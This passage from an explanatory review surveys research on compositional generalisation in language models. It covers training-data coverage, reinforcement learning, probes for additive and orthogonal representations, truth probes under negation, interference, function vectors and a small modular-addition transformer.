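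Networks with better probe scores also tended to have better held-out performance. Even when the task description simply listed the modules, networks that failed to generalise lost the information about which modules were listed in their deeper layers. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar correlation in four image generators, which produced the requested combination more often when its parts were easy to read from their activations. But they did not alter any activations, so we don't know whether the later layers used the information the probes read. Better training might improve probe scores and held-out performance separately.

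### Practice at combining

An experimenter can also train a model to work out what new words mean from examples and combine them, instead of giving it more kinds of phrase. Lake and Baroni did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using *meta-learning*, which means training a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

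Each training task gave a small transformer a few worked examples with made-up words and then asked about a new combination. A word's meaning could change between tasks, so memorising meanings didn't help. After this training, the network did about as well as people on new tasks of the same kind and made similar mistakes.

On SCAN and COGS, the method nearly eliminated errors when known words appeared in new positions. It still failed on SCAN's longer commands and COGS's new sentence structures. Word meanings changed between training tasks while the structures stayed the same, so the network got plenty of practice recombining words but none building new structures. This fits Moisio and colleagues' later finding that variety helps mainly with items of the type that varies.

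### Rewarding correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of a correct answer from the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, the model writes whole answers and receives a reward for getting the result right. Fu and Liu tested whether this second method makes a model better at new combinations.

They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the mathematical study below also uses. The model writes several answers to the same problem (eight here), and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If two of the eight are right, those two become more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are wrong and wrong answers score zero, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

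Reinforcement learning was unstable when used alone, so Fu and Liu began with supervised fine-tuning. They also tried a version that gives partial credit for using the right elements and for arranging them in the right pattern. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Held-out test | Supervised | Reward for exact answers | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
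| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CFQ, average of the MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, mostly by two or three points but by more on longer SCAN commands. Qwen2.5 7B also improved on every test, but partial credit gave it no advantage on the longer commands.

Llama's supervised score of 81% on CFQ is about four times that of Csordás and colleagues' transformers, presumably because Llama is far larger and was pretrained on a great deal of text and code, possibly including CFQ. On SCAN's longer commands, though, Llama did no better than small transformers trained from scratch, so pretraining hardly helped with that kind of novelty.

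Fu and Liu then let the models answer each question ten times and counted a success if any answer was right. On the longer SCAN commands, the supervised model's accuracy rose from 11.0% with one attempt to 23.8% with ten. The accuracy of the model trained with partial-credit rewards rose only from 23.9% to 24.4%. On the hardest CFQ split, the two models scored 83.3% and 83.6% with ten attempts. Given ten attempts, the supervised model could therefore answer nearly as many questions correctly as the model trained by reinforcement learning, which mainly made correct answers more likely at the first attempt.

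This matters to users, who usually see only one answer, but it is little evidence that the training created new reusable states. A model may already represent the parts correctly but still produce a familiar output instead of the correct one. Fu and Liu found some evidence of this on CFQ and on a set of geography questions, where the supervised model's wrong answers contained more of the three-token sequences common in training.

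### Skills trained separately

Improvement carried over to combinations much less in a study that trained a model only on separate skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built mathematical problems from 40 templates, each of which exercises one method of solution. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, on two skills separately, using GRPO on 1,000 problems. They then tested it on problems that need both skills.

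The model improved strongly on the separate skills, but in almost all cases the gains did not carry over reliably to the combined problems. When the test had harder problems of the same kind instead, the gains could carry over well. On logic puzzles, for example, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 points on problems as difficult as those in training and by 53 points on more difficult ones. (In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points.)

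This result needs care, because solving a combined problem can take more than the two trained skills. In one example from *OMEGA*, the training problems ask for the highest common factor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial, which are the ordinary numbers that make it zero. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of:

*f*(*x*) = *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *g*(*x*) = *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4

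These factorise as (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1. But the only real root of *f* is 1, and those of *g* are 2 and −2. A model that carried out the trained procedure perfectly would find no common root and might answer that the polynomials share no factor. Solving the problem requires recognising that a factor need not have a real root, which the training problem doesn't teach.

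Sun and colleagues chose such problems because they wanted combinations that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. The test therefore measures mathematical flexibility well but reuse poorly. In Fu and Liu's terms for a held-out combination, the primitives may all have appeared in training, but the rule that combines them has not.

### Composed examples as training material

Practice on isolated skills may never be enough if the model also has to learn the rule for combining them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *skills*, which are single operations such as substitution, from *routing*, which determines the input to each operation. For example, solving two equations may require deriving *x* = 2*y* + 1 from one and substituting it into the other. The substitution is a skill, and getting the derived expression to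 the right equation is routing.

The experiments use operations on strings of letters. The model trains on combinations of three operations, and the test includes new combinations and longer ones with four. Reinforcement learning on combined examples made the model as accurate on single operations as training on those operations directly did, and the model also generalised to new combinations.

The most relevant experiment left one skill or routing pattern out of the reinforcement learning, then added examples of it. The model's performance on combinations recovered when those examples used the missing skill or pattern within combinations, but not when they showed it in isolation. A model can therefore be trained on an operation by itself and still be unable to use it as a step in a longer solution, much as Zhang's transformer had learned a birth year but could not use it as the second step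 in answering a question.

Kong and colleagues explain the roles of the two training methods with a simple model. Suppose supervised examples show one worked solution per problem. Certain steps then always occur together, and the model has no way to tell which step did what. When it writes its own solutions, some of them vary the steps, and the rewards show which variations matter. If the model takes a useful step in a share *p* of its attempts, and attempts with the step succeed more often by Δ than attempts without it, then the share among successful attempts is higher by:

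*p*(1 − *p*)Δ / (overall success rate)

For example, suppose the model takes the step in 20% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of attempts with the step but only 10% of those without it. Its overall success rate is 20%, and 60% of its successful attempts contain the step, so training on successes would make the model much more likely to take it. But if the model never takes the step, *p* is zero and this training cannot reinforce it.

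Accordingly, they got the best results when supervised examples covered every skill and routing pattern within combinations, and reinforcement learning then focused on combinations missing from those examples. The formula may also explain why reinforcement learning in Fu and Liu's experiments mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce.

Kong and colleagues' models write out their steps, so an operation can take its input from that text. The study shows how a model learns to use a skill in new solutions, but it can't show that the same internal state represents the skill throughout.

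### Why the findings disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic studies differ in what the models trained on and in what the tests demanded.

| Study | Combinations in training | Held-out test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moisio and colleagues | Many kinds of noun phrase as both subject and object | A known kind of phrase in a new position | From 1.7% to 92.4% |
| Redhardt and colleagues | Many connected selections of modules | New selections from the same modules | At least 95% of the variation explained |
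| Fu and Liu | SCAN commands of up to 22 actions | SCAN commands of 24 actions or more | From 11.9% to 23.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Two skills in one problem | Little reliable improvement |
| Kong and colleagues | Combinations of three operations | New combinations, including longer ones | Success if each operation had appeared in combinations |

*Coverage* explains the sharpest contrast. Redhardt's networks trained on many combinations of each common module, while Sun's model trained on none. The failures that Redhardt's group produced by isolating modules suggest that even a large network would struggle with Sun's training data. (By the coverage principle, a learner that only swaps familiar fragments would have nothing to work with.)

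*Depth* also matters. Redhardt's modules all act in a single step, and most of Moisio's tests put a familiar phrase in a new place without adding levels. The SCAN length test requires more steps than any training example does. Fu and Liu found that accuracy fell further as commands got longer, even after reinforcement learning. Kong's results show that some extension is possible, but only from three operations to four.

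*Supervision* determines what a model can learn from its data. Supervised examples can show the model a combination it would never produce by itself, whereas outcome rewards can only strengthen what it already does sometimes. Outcome rewards therefore work best after examples have shown the model the parts used together.

These differences are a plausible explanation, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. A more direct experiment would train one model on the separate mathematical skills from Sun's study and on several combined pairs of them, then test it on a pair it had never seen combined. If it did much better than a model trained on the same number of problems but only on separate skills, coverage would be the likely reason.

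### Splitting the task outside the model

A developer can also avoid asking the model for new combinations. Zhang and Khattab argued in July 2026 that an external program can supply the generalisation by splitting an unfamiliar task into calls that are each familiar to the model. For example, a program could ask the model who wrote a book, then insert that name into a second question about the author's birth year.

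This can let a system handle much longer chains than the model manages alone, although errors still accumulate. If each call succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten calls in a ten-call chain succeed about 60% of the time.

If a person wrote the program, the model produces the individual answers, but the program combines them. We could check this by running the same program with a different model that answers single questions equally well. If the second model does just as well on the long chains, the first model's results did not depend on how it combines facts.

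If the model wrote the program, it also split the task into separate calls, and for many purposes that ability may be all a developer needs. But the model may have seen many programs with the same structure in training. To test whether it can devise new ways of splitting a task, we would have to hold out ways of splitting as well as particular tasks. The individual calls still wouldn't test whether the model can combine two internal states, because no call requires it to.

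Some combinations can't be split this way, because the two conditions have to hold in the same words and the model must at some point satisfy both at once. If a program asks for French prose and then asks the model to turn it into verse, the second call is itself a request for French verse. Starting with an English poem and translating it into French has the same problem.

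## Measuring whether a representation keeps its form across combinations

If a model has a reusable state for French, that state should have the same form in verse as in prose. Researchers check this by comparing activations from different combinations. The simplest hypothesis they test is that activations add up:

*h*(*a*, *b*) = *c* + *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)

Here *h*(*a*, *b*) is the activation when conditions *a* and *b* are both present, *c* is a constant, and each condition contributes its own vector. A representation that fits this formula is *additive*. We saw the same kind of sum earlier as an explanation of a model's outputs, but this one describes its internal states.

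### Predicting the fourth cell

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and that we have measured three cells of a small grid.

| | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (0, 4) |
| French | (4, 2) | ? |

Suppose English prose is at (1, 1). Switching from English to French in prose adds (3, 1), and switching from prose to verse in English adds (−1, 3). If the representation is additive, French verse must be at (1, 1) + (3, 1) + (−1, 3) = (3, 5). The additive formula can fit any three of the four combinations exactly, so only the fourth tests it.

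Now suppose French verse is actually at (−3, 3). The formula needs an *interaction term*, a correction that applies only to this pair, of (−6, −2). In verse, going from English to French adds (−3, −1), the opposite of what it adds in prose. This is an extreme case, but something very similar happens in language models.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers and also reflect the topic and wording of the request, so we would average over many requests in each cell and accept a small error. A reasonable standard for that error is how far the average for French verse moves when we use a different sample of requests.

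Researchers often summarise the fit over a whole grid with *R*², which is 1 if sums of separate vectors reproduce every activation and 0 if they do no better than the overall average. In our extreme example, *R*² is 0.67 when we fit the formula to all four cells, although the vector for French reverses between prose and verse. All of the 0.67 comes from the difference between prose and verse. Four unrelated states of equal length would also give 0.67, and twelve, from four languages and three styles, would give 0.45. An *R*² of 0.5 on a small grid may therefore mean very little, and predicting cells left out of the fit is a safer test.

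### Training a probe in one condition and testing it in another

The additive formula applies to the whole activation, but we may only want to know whether "French" is represented the same way in prose and verse. To test this, we can train a linear probe to tell French from English on prose alone, then try it on verse. Bernardi and colleagues introduced this test in 2020 for recordings of neurons in monkeys, and called the resulting accuracy *cross-condition generalisation performance*.

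In our example, a probe trained on prose could score each activation (*x*, *y*) as 3*x* + *y*. English prose scores 4 and French prose scores 14, so it calls anything above 9 French. English verse scores 4, which is correct. The result for French verse depends on where its activation lies:

| Position of French verse | Additive prediction of (3, 5) | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | Right | 14, so French |
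| (2, 8) | Wrong | 14, so French |
| (−3, 3) | Wrong | −6, so English |

The middle row shows that the probe test is less demanding. There is an interaction, but it doesn't affect the direction the probe reads.

Testing the probe on a different condition matters because a probe trained on all four cells can succeed even if the cells share no state. Suppose each cell's state is a 1 in its own one of four positions and zeros elsewhere. A probe trained on every cell can learn that two of these positions mean French. But a probe trained only on prose gives no weight to the positions used for verse, so it scores both verse cells at zero and does no better than chance.

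In a similar test, Redhardt and colleagues trained probes on familiar selections of modules and tested them on new ones. In both designs, a failure can come from the probe rather than the model's representation. A probe trained only on prose cannot separate "French" from "French prose", and the model might not separate them either. If dialogue is also available, it is better to train the probe on both prose and dialogue and test it on verse.

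### Truth probes and negation

Researchers have applied the test most often to probes for truth. They train a linear probe on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and test it on statements containing "not". In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes can fail on the negated statements, as did Bürger and colleagues.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the failure depends on the layer. It measures success with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes for affirmative statements were already almost perfect at layer 4. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers generalised well.

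A probe could label every true statement false and vice versa if it had learned to detect whether the city and country belong together instead of whether the statement is true.

| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Spain | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Spain | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, matching and truth go together, so a probe trained on those rows could learn to detect either one. In the last two rows, they are opposites. If an early layer just adds a vector for "match" and a vector for "not", the "match" vector is the same with or without negation, but the difference between true and false statements reverses when "not" is added. The same four activations are therefore additive when labeled by matching but show a strong interaction when labeled by truth. To represent truth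 the same way in all four rows, the model has to compute the exclusive or of matching and negation, which it can't do by adding a separate vector for each.

The most recent follow-up, *Represented but misread* (2026), compares probes with the models' own answers. It measures both with *d*′, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements in units of their spread, so a negative value means that false statements scored higher on average. Two thirds of the way through the network, probes could decode the truth of every negated statement in two base models (models without fine-tuning). But a probe trained on simple affirmative statements scored false negated statements higher on average than true ones.

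| | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's own answers to negated statements | 0.80 | −0.88 |
| Probe trained on simple statements, base model | −1.28 | −1.43 |
| The same probe method after supervised fine-tuning | +0.69 | +3.05 |

The base models therefore contained the information, but in a different form from the one they used for simple statements. Supervised fine-tuning corrected both the probe's transfer and the answers. The answers may have been poor because later layers read the "match" direction, but *Represented but misread* does not test whether the answers followed that direction from one statement to the next.

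This result also bears on a disagreement about whether a probe's failure is due to the probe or the language model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that transfer across negation may depend more on the model than on the type of probe. The change after fine-tuning supports this, since the probe's training method stayed the same and only the model changed.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes generalise better when they are trained on both statements and their opposites, because fewer misleading features then correlate with truth. However, experimenters can't use a probe trained on negated statements to test whether truth keeps its form under negation, so they must vary something else, such as the topic or grammatical structure.

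### Homomorphism error

The additive formula is too strict for a command such as "jump twice", because the model could reuse its representations of both words even if "twice" changes the state for "jump" in some regular way other than addition. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) allow for this by learning the rule of combination from the activations.

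A *homomorphism* is a mapping that preserves an operation. The logarithm is one, because it turns multiplication into addition: log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*. An and Du ask whether a model's activations similarly preserve the way in which words combine. If Φ(*e*) is the activation for an expression *e*, ∘ joins two expressions and ⋆ is the learned rule for combining their activations, then:

homomorphism error = average distance between Φ(*e*₁ ∘ *e*₂) and Φ(*e*₁) ⋆ Φ(*e*₂)

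The test fits three kinds of rule, from a linear map to a small neural network, and averages their errors. It gives one error for modifiers, such as "twice", and another for sequences, such as "look then walk".

The experiments use small transformers trained from scratch on commands like those in SCAN. In the main experiment, the training commands had up to two actions, and the researchers inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words, such as "foo". The test commands had 5 to 12 actions and no meaningless words. As the number of meaningless words in training increased, test accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to these results explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. This is a good fit, but accuracy only varied by about five points, and the meaningless words could have affected accuracy and the modifier error separately.

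An and Du then added the modifier error to the training loss. Models trained this way had lower homomorphism error and significantly higher test accuracy (*p* = 0.023). This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the training objective and kept the data the same.

It is less clear what the objective rewards. The penalty compares the rule's output with an activation for "jump twice", which An and Du define as the average of the vectors at "jump" and "twice". The rule takes these same two vectors as input, so it could reach zero error by averaging them, whether or not the model had any reusable state for "jump". The error could also fall because the activations got smaller or less varied, and either change might help a small model cope with noise.

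A stricter version would take the states for "jump" and "twice" from other commands, fit the rule on some pairs of words, and check whether the rule predicts the model's activation for a pair left out of the fit. The existing test also uses longer commands rather than new pairs, so in Hupkes and colleagues' terms it measures productivity more than systematicity.

### The argument for linear, perpendicular states

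These tests check whether a model has an additive representation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under certain assumptions, a model that generalises must have one. They also argue that the vectors for different conditions must be *orthogonal* (perpendicular), so that changing the style does not move the representation along the direction for language.

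Their proof concerns a fixed network that turns each input into an activation, and linear classifiers that read the conditions from it. Each condition has two values, such as French and English. They require three things:

- **Divisibility:** the classifiers have room for every combination, so that some activation would count as both French and verse.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations get all the others right.
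- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

With two conditions, the permitted sets are any three of the four combinations. With *k* conditions, one version of the proof permits any set of 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Another permits sets of only *k* + 1 combinations, consisting of a starting combination and *k* others that each differ from it in one condition.

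Our example shows why additivity isn't enough. The changes for French, (3, 1), and for verse, (−1, 3), are perpendicular. Suppose verse adds (1, 4) instead, so that English verse is at (2, 5) and French verse is at (5, 6). The grid is still additive, but it is now a slanted parallelogram. The proof assumes that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

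If we leave out French verse, the classifier scores activations as 4*x* − *y*, with a threshold of 8.5. French verse scores 14, so the classifier correctly labels it French. If we leave out English verse instead, the classifier scores activations as 3*x* + *y*, with a threshold of 9. English verse scores 11, so the classifier wrongly labels it French. In the original grid, the classifier is the same whichever cell we leave out, and it always classifies the missing cell correctly.

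The conclusion depends heavily on the stability requirement. A developer would usually be satisfied if two classifiers gave the same answers, even if one was 80% confident and the other 95%. Uselis and colleagues describe the requirement as an idealisation. They also keep the network fixed and retrain only the classifiers, whereas ordinary training changes all the layers together. The later layers of a language model are not linear classifiers, so they might recognise French in prose and in verse in different ways.

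The experiments cover only networks that process images, from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Uselis and colleagues fitted the additive formula to activations for images that varied in properties such as shape, size and colour. *R*² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Networks with a higher *R*² also tended to recognise properties better in combinations that were absent from the classifiers' training data. Changing different properties shifted the activations in directions that were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights.

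So existing image networks have some of the predicted structure, but much of each activation doesn't fit the formula. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, an earlier paper by the same authors, describes an intermediate stage where a network's features distinguish the training categories but are not additive. An ordinary probe might score highly at that stage, which is another reason to test probes on new combinations.

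The prediction applies only to conditions that can occur together. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reports that concepts from different attributes, such as "blue" and "cube", are roughly orthogonal, while concepts from the same attribute, such as "red" and "green", are not. We would therefore expect "French" to be perpendicular to "verse", but not necessarily to "German". The theory also leaves out how the parts relate to each other. It covers whether a picture contains a cat and a person, but not which one is on top of the other, or who loves whom in "John loves Mary".

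### Predicting which combinations will fail

If overlapping directions cause a language model to fail, we might be able to predict its failures before testing any combinations. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try this in *Adversarial Concept Search*, using questions that join two facts, such as what year the writer of *1984* was born.

If the directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.5, one unit of the first concept adds half a unit to a reading along the second. A perfect decoder could correct for this overlap, but Lu and colleagues assume that real models decode imperfectly, so that closer directions lead to more errors.

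The method has four steps:

1. Keep only the questions for which the model gets both single facts right.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each single question ("author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell").
3. Group similar prompts, such as those for the same kind of task, and subtract the group's average from each activation.
4. Rank the combined questions by the overlap between their two activations.

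For a set of *n* concepts with directions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, they define *compositional interference* as:

CI = maxᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

This finds the concept that overlaps most with the others. With two concepts, it is half the absolute cosine similarity.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, failed 78.4% of the combined questions in this test. A standard way to score the interference ranking is to go down it from most interference to least and average the share of failures among the questions covered so far. The ranking scored 0.873, while a random ranking would score about 0.784.

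Interference predicts accuracy much better for groups of questions than for single ones. When Lu and colleagues divided the ranked questions into bins, the correlation between interference and accuracy was about −0.86. For individual questions it was −0.21, so interference explained only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer was right. A developer could use interference to help choose difficult test cases, but not to tell whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

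Subtracting the group averages was also essential. Without that step, the ranking scored 0.778, slightly worse than chance, and the correlation for individual questions changed sign to +0.18. The groups of prompts differed in both typical overlap and difficulty, which hid the relationship within each group. Lu and colleagues found the groups by inspecting plots of the activations, so another researcher might group the prompts differently and get a different result.

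The second task, recalling a fact in another language, is closer to our example. They represented the fact by its activation in English, and the language by a set of directions along which activations vary strongly across ordinary texts in that language. Interference predicted failures better than chance in all ten languages. The correlation for individual questions ranged from −0.08 in Chinese to −0.29 in Dutch. A developer could use this to find questions the model is likely to fail without first paying to translate all of them.

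The correlation could still have another cause. For example, rare facts might have unusual activations and also be harder to combine. Lu and colleagues checked this on small transformers trained on SCAN, where they knew all the training data. Interference usually predicted failures better than the frequency of words or word pairs did. They also trained many models on the same data with different random starting points, and compared how well 75 models' rankings predicted each model's failures. When these rankings were ordered from worst to best predictor, a model's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. Some of the predictive information was therefore specific to the model, but most of it seems to be shared by models trained on the same data.

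Interference is also a different property from reuse. The method measures only activations for the separate parts, so it can't show whether those parts keep their form when the model combines them. Two states could be perpendicular when measured separately and still change completely in the combined question.

### Good probes and bad answers

A model can have activations that look compositional and still perform badly. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared how compositional the activations looked with how well the models performed, using three adjective-noun tasks and twelve models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families.

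In the first task, a model has to judge whether a sentence stays true without its adjective. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. In the second, the model has to decide whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. In the third, it has to decide whether "coat" is closer in meaning to "trenchcoat" or "turncoat".

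The models' answers varied widely in quality. On the first task, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 78.0 and the instruction-tuned version 18.0. On the third, accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%, and larger models often did worse. Yet the internal states of all twelve models scored above a random baseline. For the first two tasks, this was usually clearest in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't consistently use it in their answers.

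Some models may have had a simpler problem and given the same answer to every question. On the second task, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, which is the weighted F1 for a constant answer when half the questions have each answer. Three models scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, which would also result from a constant answer if it was right about 85% of the time. These models may not have responded to the question format, in which case we can learn little from their scores about whether they can combine adjectives and nouns.

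The comparison also favours the probes. The second dataset has about 60,000 labelled training examples, from which a linear classifier might learn that "red" usually carries over to a broader category and "small" usually doesn't, even if the language model hasn't learned this. Because these probes predict the answer to the task, they don't show that "red" has the same internal state in "red car" and "red vehicle". Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish a causal link between the internal states and the answers.

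### States that the model may not use

All the measurements so far are compatible with a model that doesn't use the state being measured. Suppose we add a third number to the activations in our original example. This number is 1 for French prose and 0 for the other three cells, and the later layers use it alone to determine the output language.

The first two numbers still fit the additive formula exactly. A French probe trained on all three numbers in prose also transfers to verse. It computes 3*x* + *y* + *z* and labels an activation French if the result is above 9.5, and French verse scores 14. But the third number is 0 for French verse, so the model answers every request for it in English. The representation of French therefore meets our first two requirements for reuse but not the third, which is that later computation uses it in the same way.

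The opposite mistake is also possible. A large interaction might change only parts of the model's state that later layers don't use. The additive formula would then fit poorly even though the model reuses the parts that affect its output.

To find out what the later layers use, we have to change the activations. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, replaced the vectors for the pieces of a word with a single combined vector and let the model continue. The model had to name a word from its definition, and they used only definitions it had originally answered correctly. Averaging the pieces near the start of Llama 3 8B reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points. Averaging them a quarter of the way through the network reduced it by about 6 points, and averaging them at the end reduced it by about 2. Even a merger that makes sense linguistically can remove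 something the early layers still need, which is another reason to be cautious about treating an average of two word vectors as the state for a phrase.

Merging vectors also shortens the sequence and gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training. Either effect could cause such damage, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model lacks a stable state for the word. A more specific intervention would change one condition and leave everything else alone. In our three-number example, adding (3, 1, 0) to the activation for English verse would produce the state that the probe classifies as French verse, but the model would still write in English. Adding (0, 0, 1) would make it switch to French.

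## Moving a representation into a new combination

In our three-number example, we could tell which number set the output language only by editing the numbers. We can test reuse in a real model the same way. We compute a steering vector for "French" from requests for prose, add it to the activations for a request for English verse, and check whether the model writes French verse. Unlike a probe, this tests our third requirement for reuse, that later layers use the state in the same way.

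The vector has to come from combinations other than the one we test. If we copied it from a request for French verse, the model might be using a state for "French verse" that is unrelated to its state for French prose. This also makes leakage less of a problem than in tests of behaviour. A model may have memorised many French poems, but a vector computed only from prose shouldn't produce French verse unless the model represents the two in a related way.

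We also need controls. Adding a random vector of the same length tests whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. Adding a vector for German tests whether the edit produces a particular language or just pushes the output away from English. We should also check that the answer is still verse on the requested topic.

A successful edit shows that later layers can use the state when we supply it. The model might normally get the same information by another route, so some experimenters block the other routes before making the edit.

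### Function vectors

The studies of bridge values moved intermediate results, such as the country Japan, between prompts. We can also move an operation, such as "give the opposite of this word". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to do this with prompts that show a task only through examples.

They first averaged the output of each attention head at the last token over many prompts for one task. To find the most influential heads, they gave the model prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used ten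 of the 448 heads.

Adding this vector about a third of the way through GPT-J made the model perform the task on a word given without any examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These tests included only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

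The vector seems to do more than raise the scores of likely output words. Todd and colleagues built a second vector to match the antonym vector's preferences among its 100 top-scoring words, but it produced antonyms only 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. The original also lost most of its effect when they added it in the late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers. A fixed shift between word vectors couldn't produce antonyms in general either. If adding a vector *v* turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so *v* would have to be zero.

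They also tried to combine operations by adding function vectors. Given a list of countries, one task is to repeat the first country, another is to repeat the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. If the parts are additive, the vector for a fourth task should be:

capital of last = copy last + capital of first − copy first

This is the same sum we used to predict French verse from three other cells. Here are some of the results for GPT-J:

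| Task, applied to the last word in a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Function vector for the task itself | Sum of the three other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capital cities, the sum worked better than showing the model ten examples of the task, so the model could perform the combination even though the examples often failed to elicit it. For French, the sum nearly always failed. Success may depend on how different the two parts are. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from a list and transforming it could use complementary mechanisms. Two conditions that affect the same words, such as French and verse, may be harder to separate.

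### One sum through a two-layer transformer

GPT-J is too large for anyone to follow every step by which a function vector takes effect. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied a network small enough to follow from input to answer. It adds numbers modulo 59, which means that totals start again from 0 after 58, so 42 + 19 gives 2. Either number can be a variable whose value appears earlier in the sequence. Without its padding, one of their examples reads:

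c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 = 36

So *c* is 1, *f* is 17 and *a* is 42, and the network has to add *f* and 19. The plus sign comes first to show that the next two items should be added.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, and a single small per-position network after the second. It computes the sum in three steps:

1. In the first attention layer, the position of each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of 17 acquires a label for *f*. The position of the equals sign attends to the two items after the plus sign, and so also acquires a label for *f*.
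2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number with the matching label, which is 17, and directly to 19. It receives one vector for each and adds them together.
3. The per-position network turns the sum of these two vectors into the answer, 36.

If the input is "+ 17 19" instead, the model can get both numbers at the equals sign without looking up a variable, and the last step is the same.

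The per-position network adds by means of waves. For numbers *n* and *m*, each of its units receives an input close to:

cos(2π*kn*/59 + α) + cos(2π*km*/59 + β)

Because *k* is a whole number, each wave repeats every 59 steps, so 61 and 2 have the same value on each wave and totals wrap round. Squaring the expression can produce a sum because the square includes the product of the two cosines, which equals half of a wave in *n* + *m* plus half of a wave in *n* − *m*. By combining many units, a network can reinforce the waves that match the correct total and cancel the rest.

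Exoo and colleagues checked that sums with variables and sums with plain numbers share the last step. When two inputs called for the same addition, the vectors entering the per-position network were very similar, even if one input used variables and the other used numbers. They then ran the per-position network without an input sequence. For every pair of numbers, they added the two vectors that the second attention layer would have supplied and passed the total to the network. It answered correctly for 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs, all but about two, so the addition step needs no information about where the numbers came from.

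The network also generalised to combinations absent from its training data. Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the number pairs in every form. If they removed 1 + 3, they also removed *c* + 3 wherever *c* was 1, and 1 + *c* wherever *c* was 3. The network got 99.4% of the withheld pairs right. Some variables appeared in training only as the first item in a sum, and others only as the second. When tested with these variables in the other position, the network was right 99.6% of the time.

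These results required enough variety in training. With plain numbers, the network generalised to new pairs only if it had trained on at least about a quarter of all pairs. To handle sums of two variables, it needed training data with at least about one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers. As in Redhardt's experiments with modules, a part seems to become reusable only after the network has trained on it in enough combinations.

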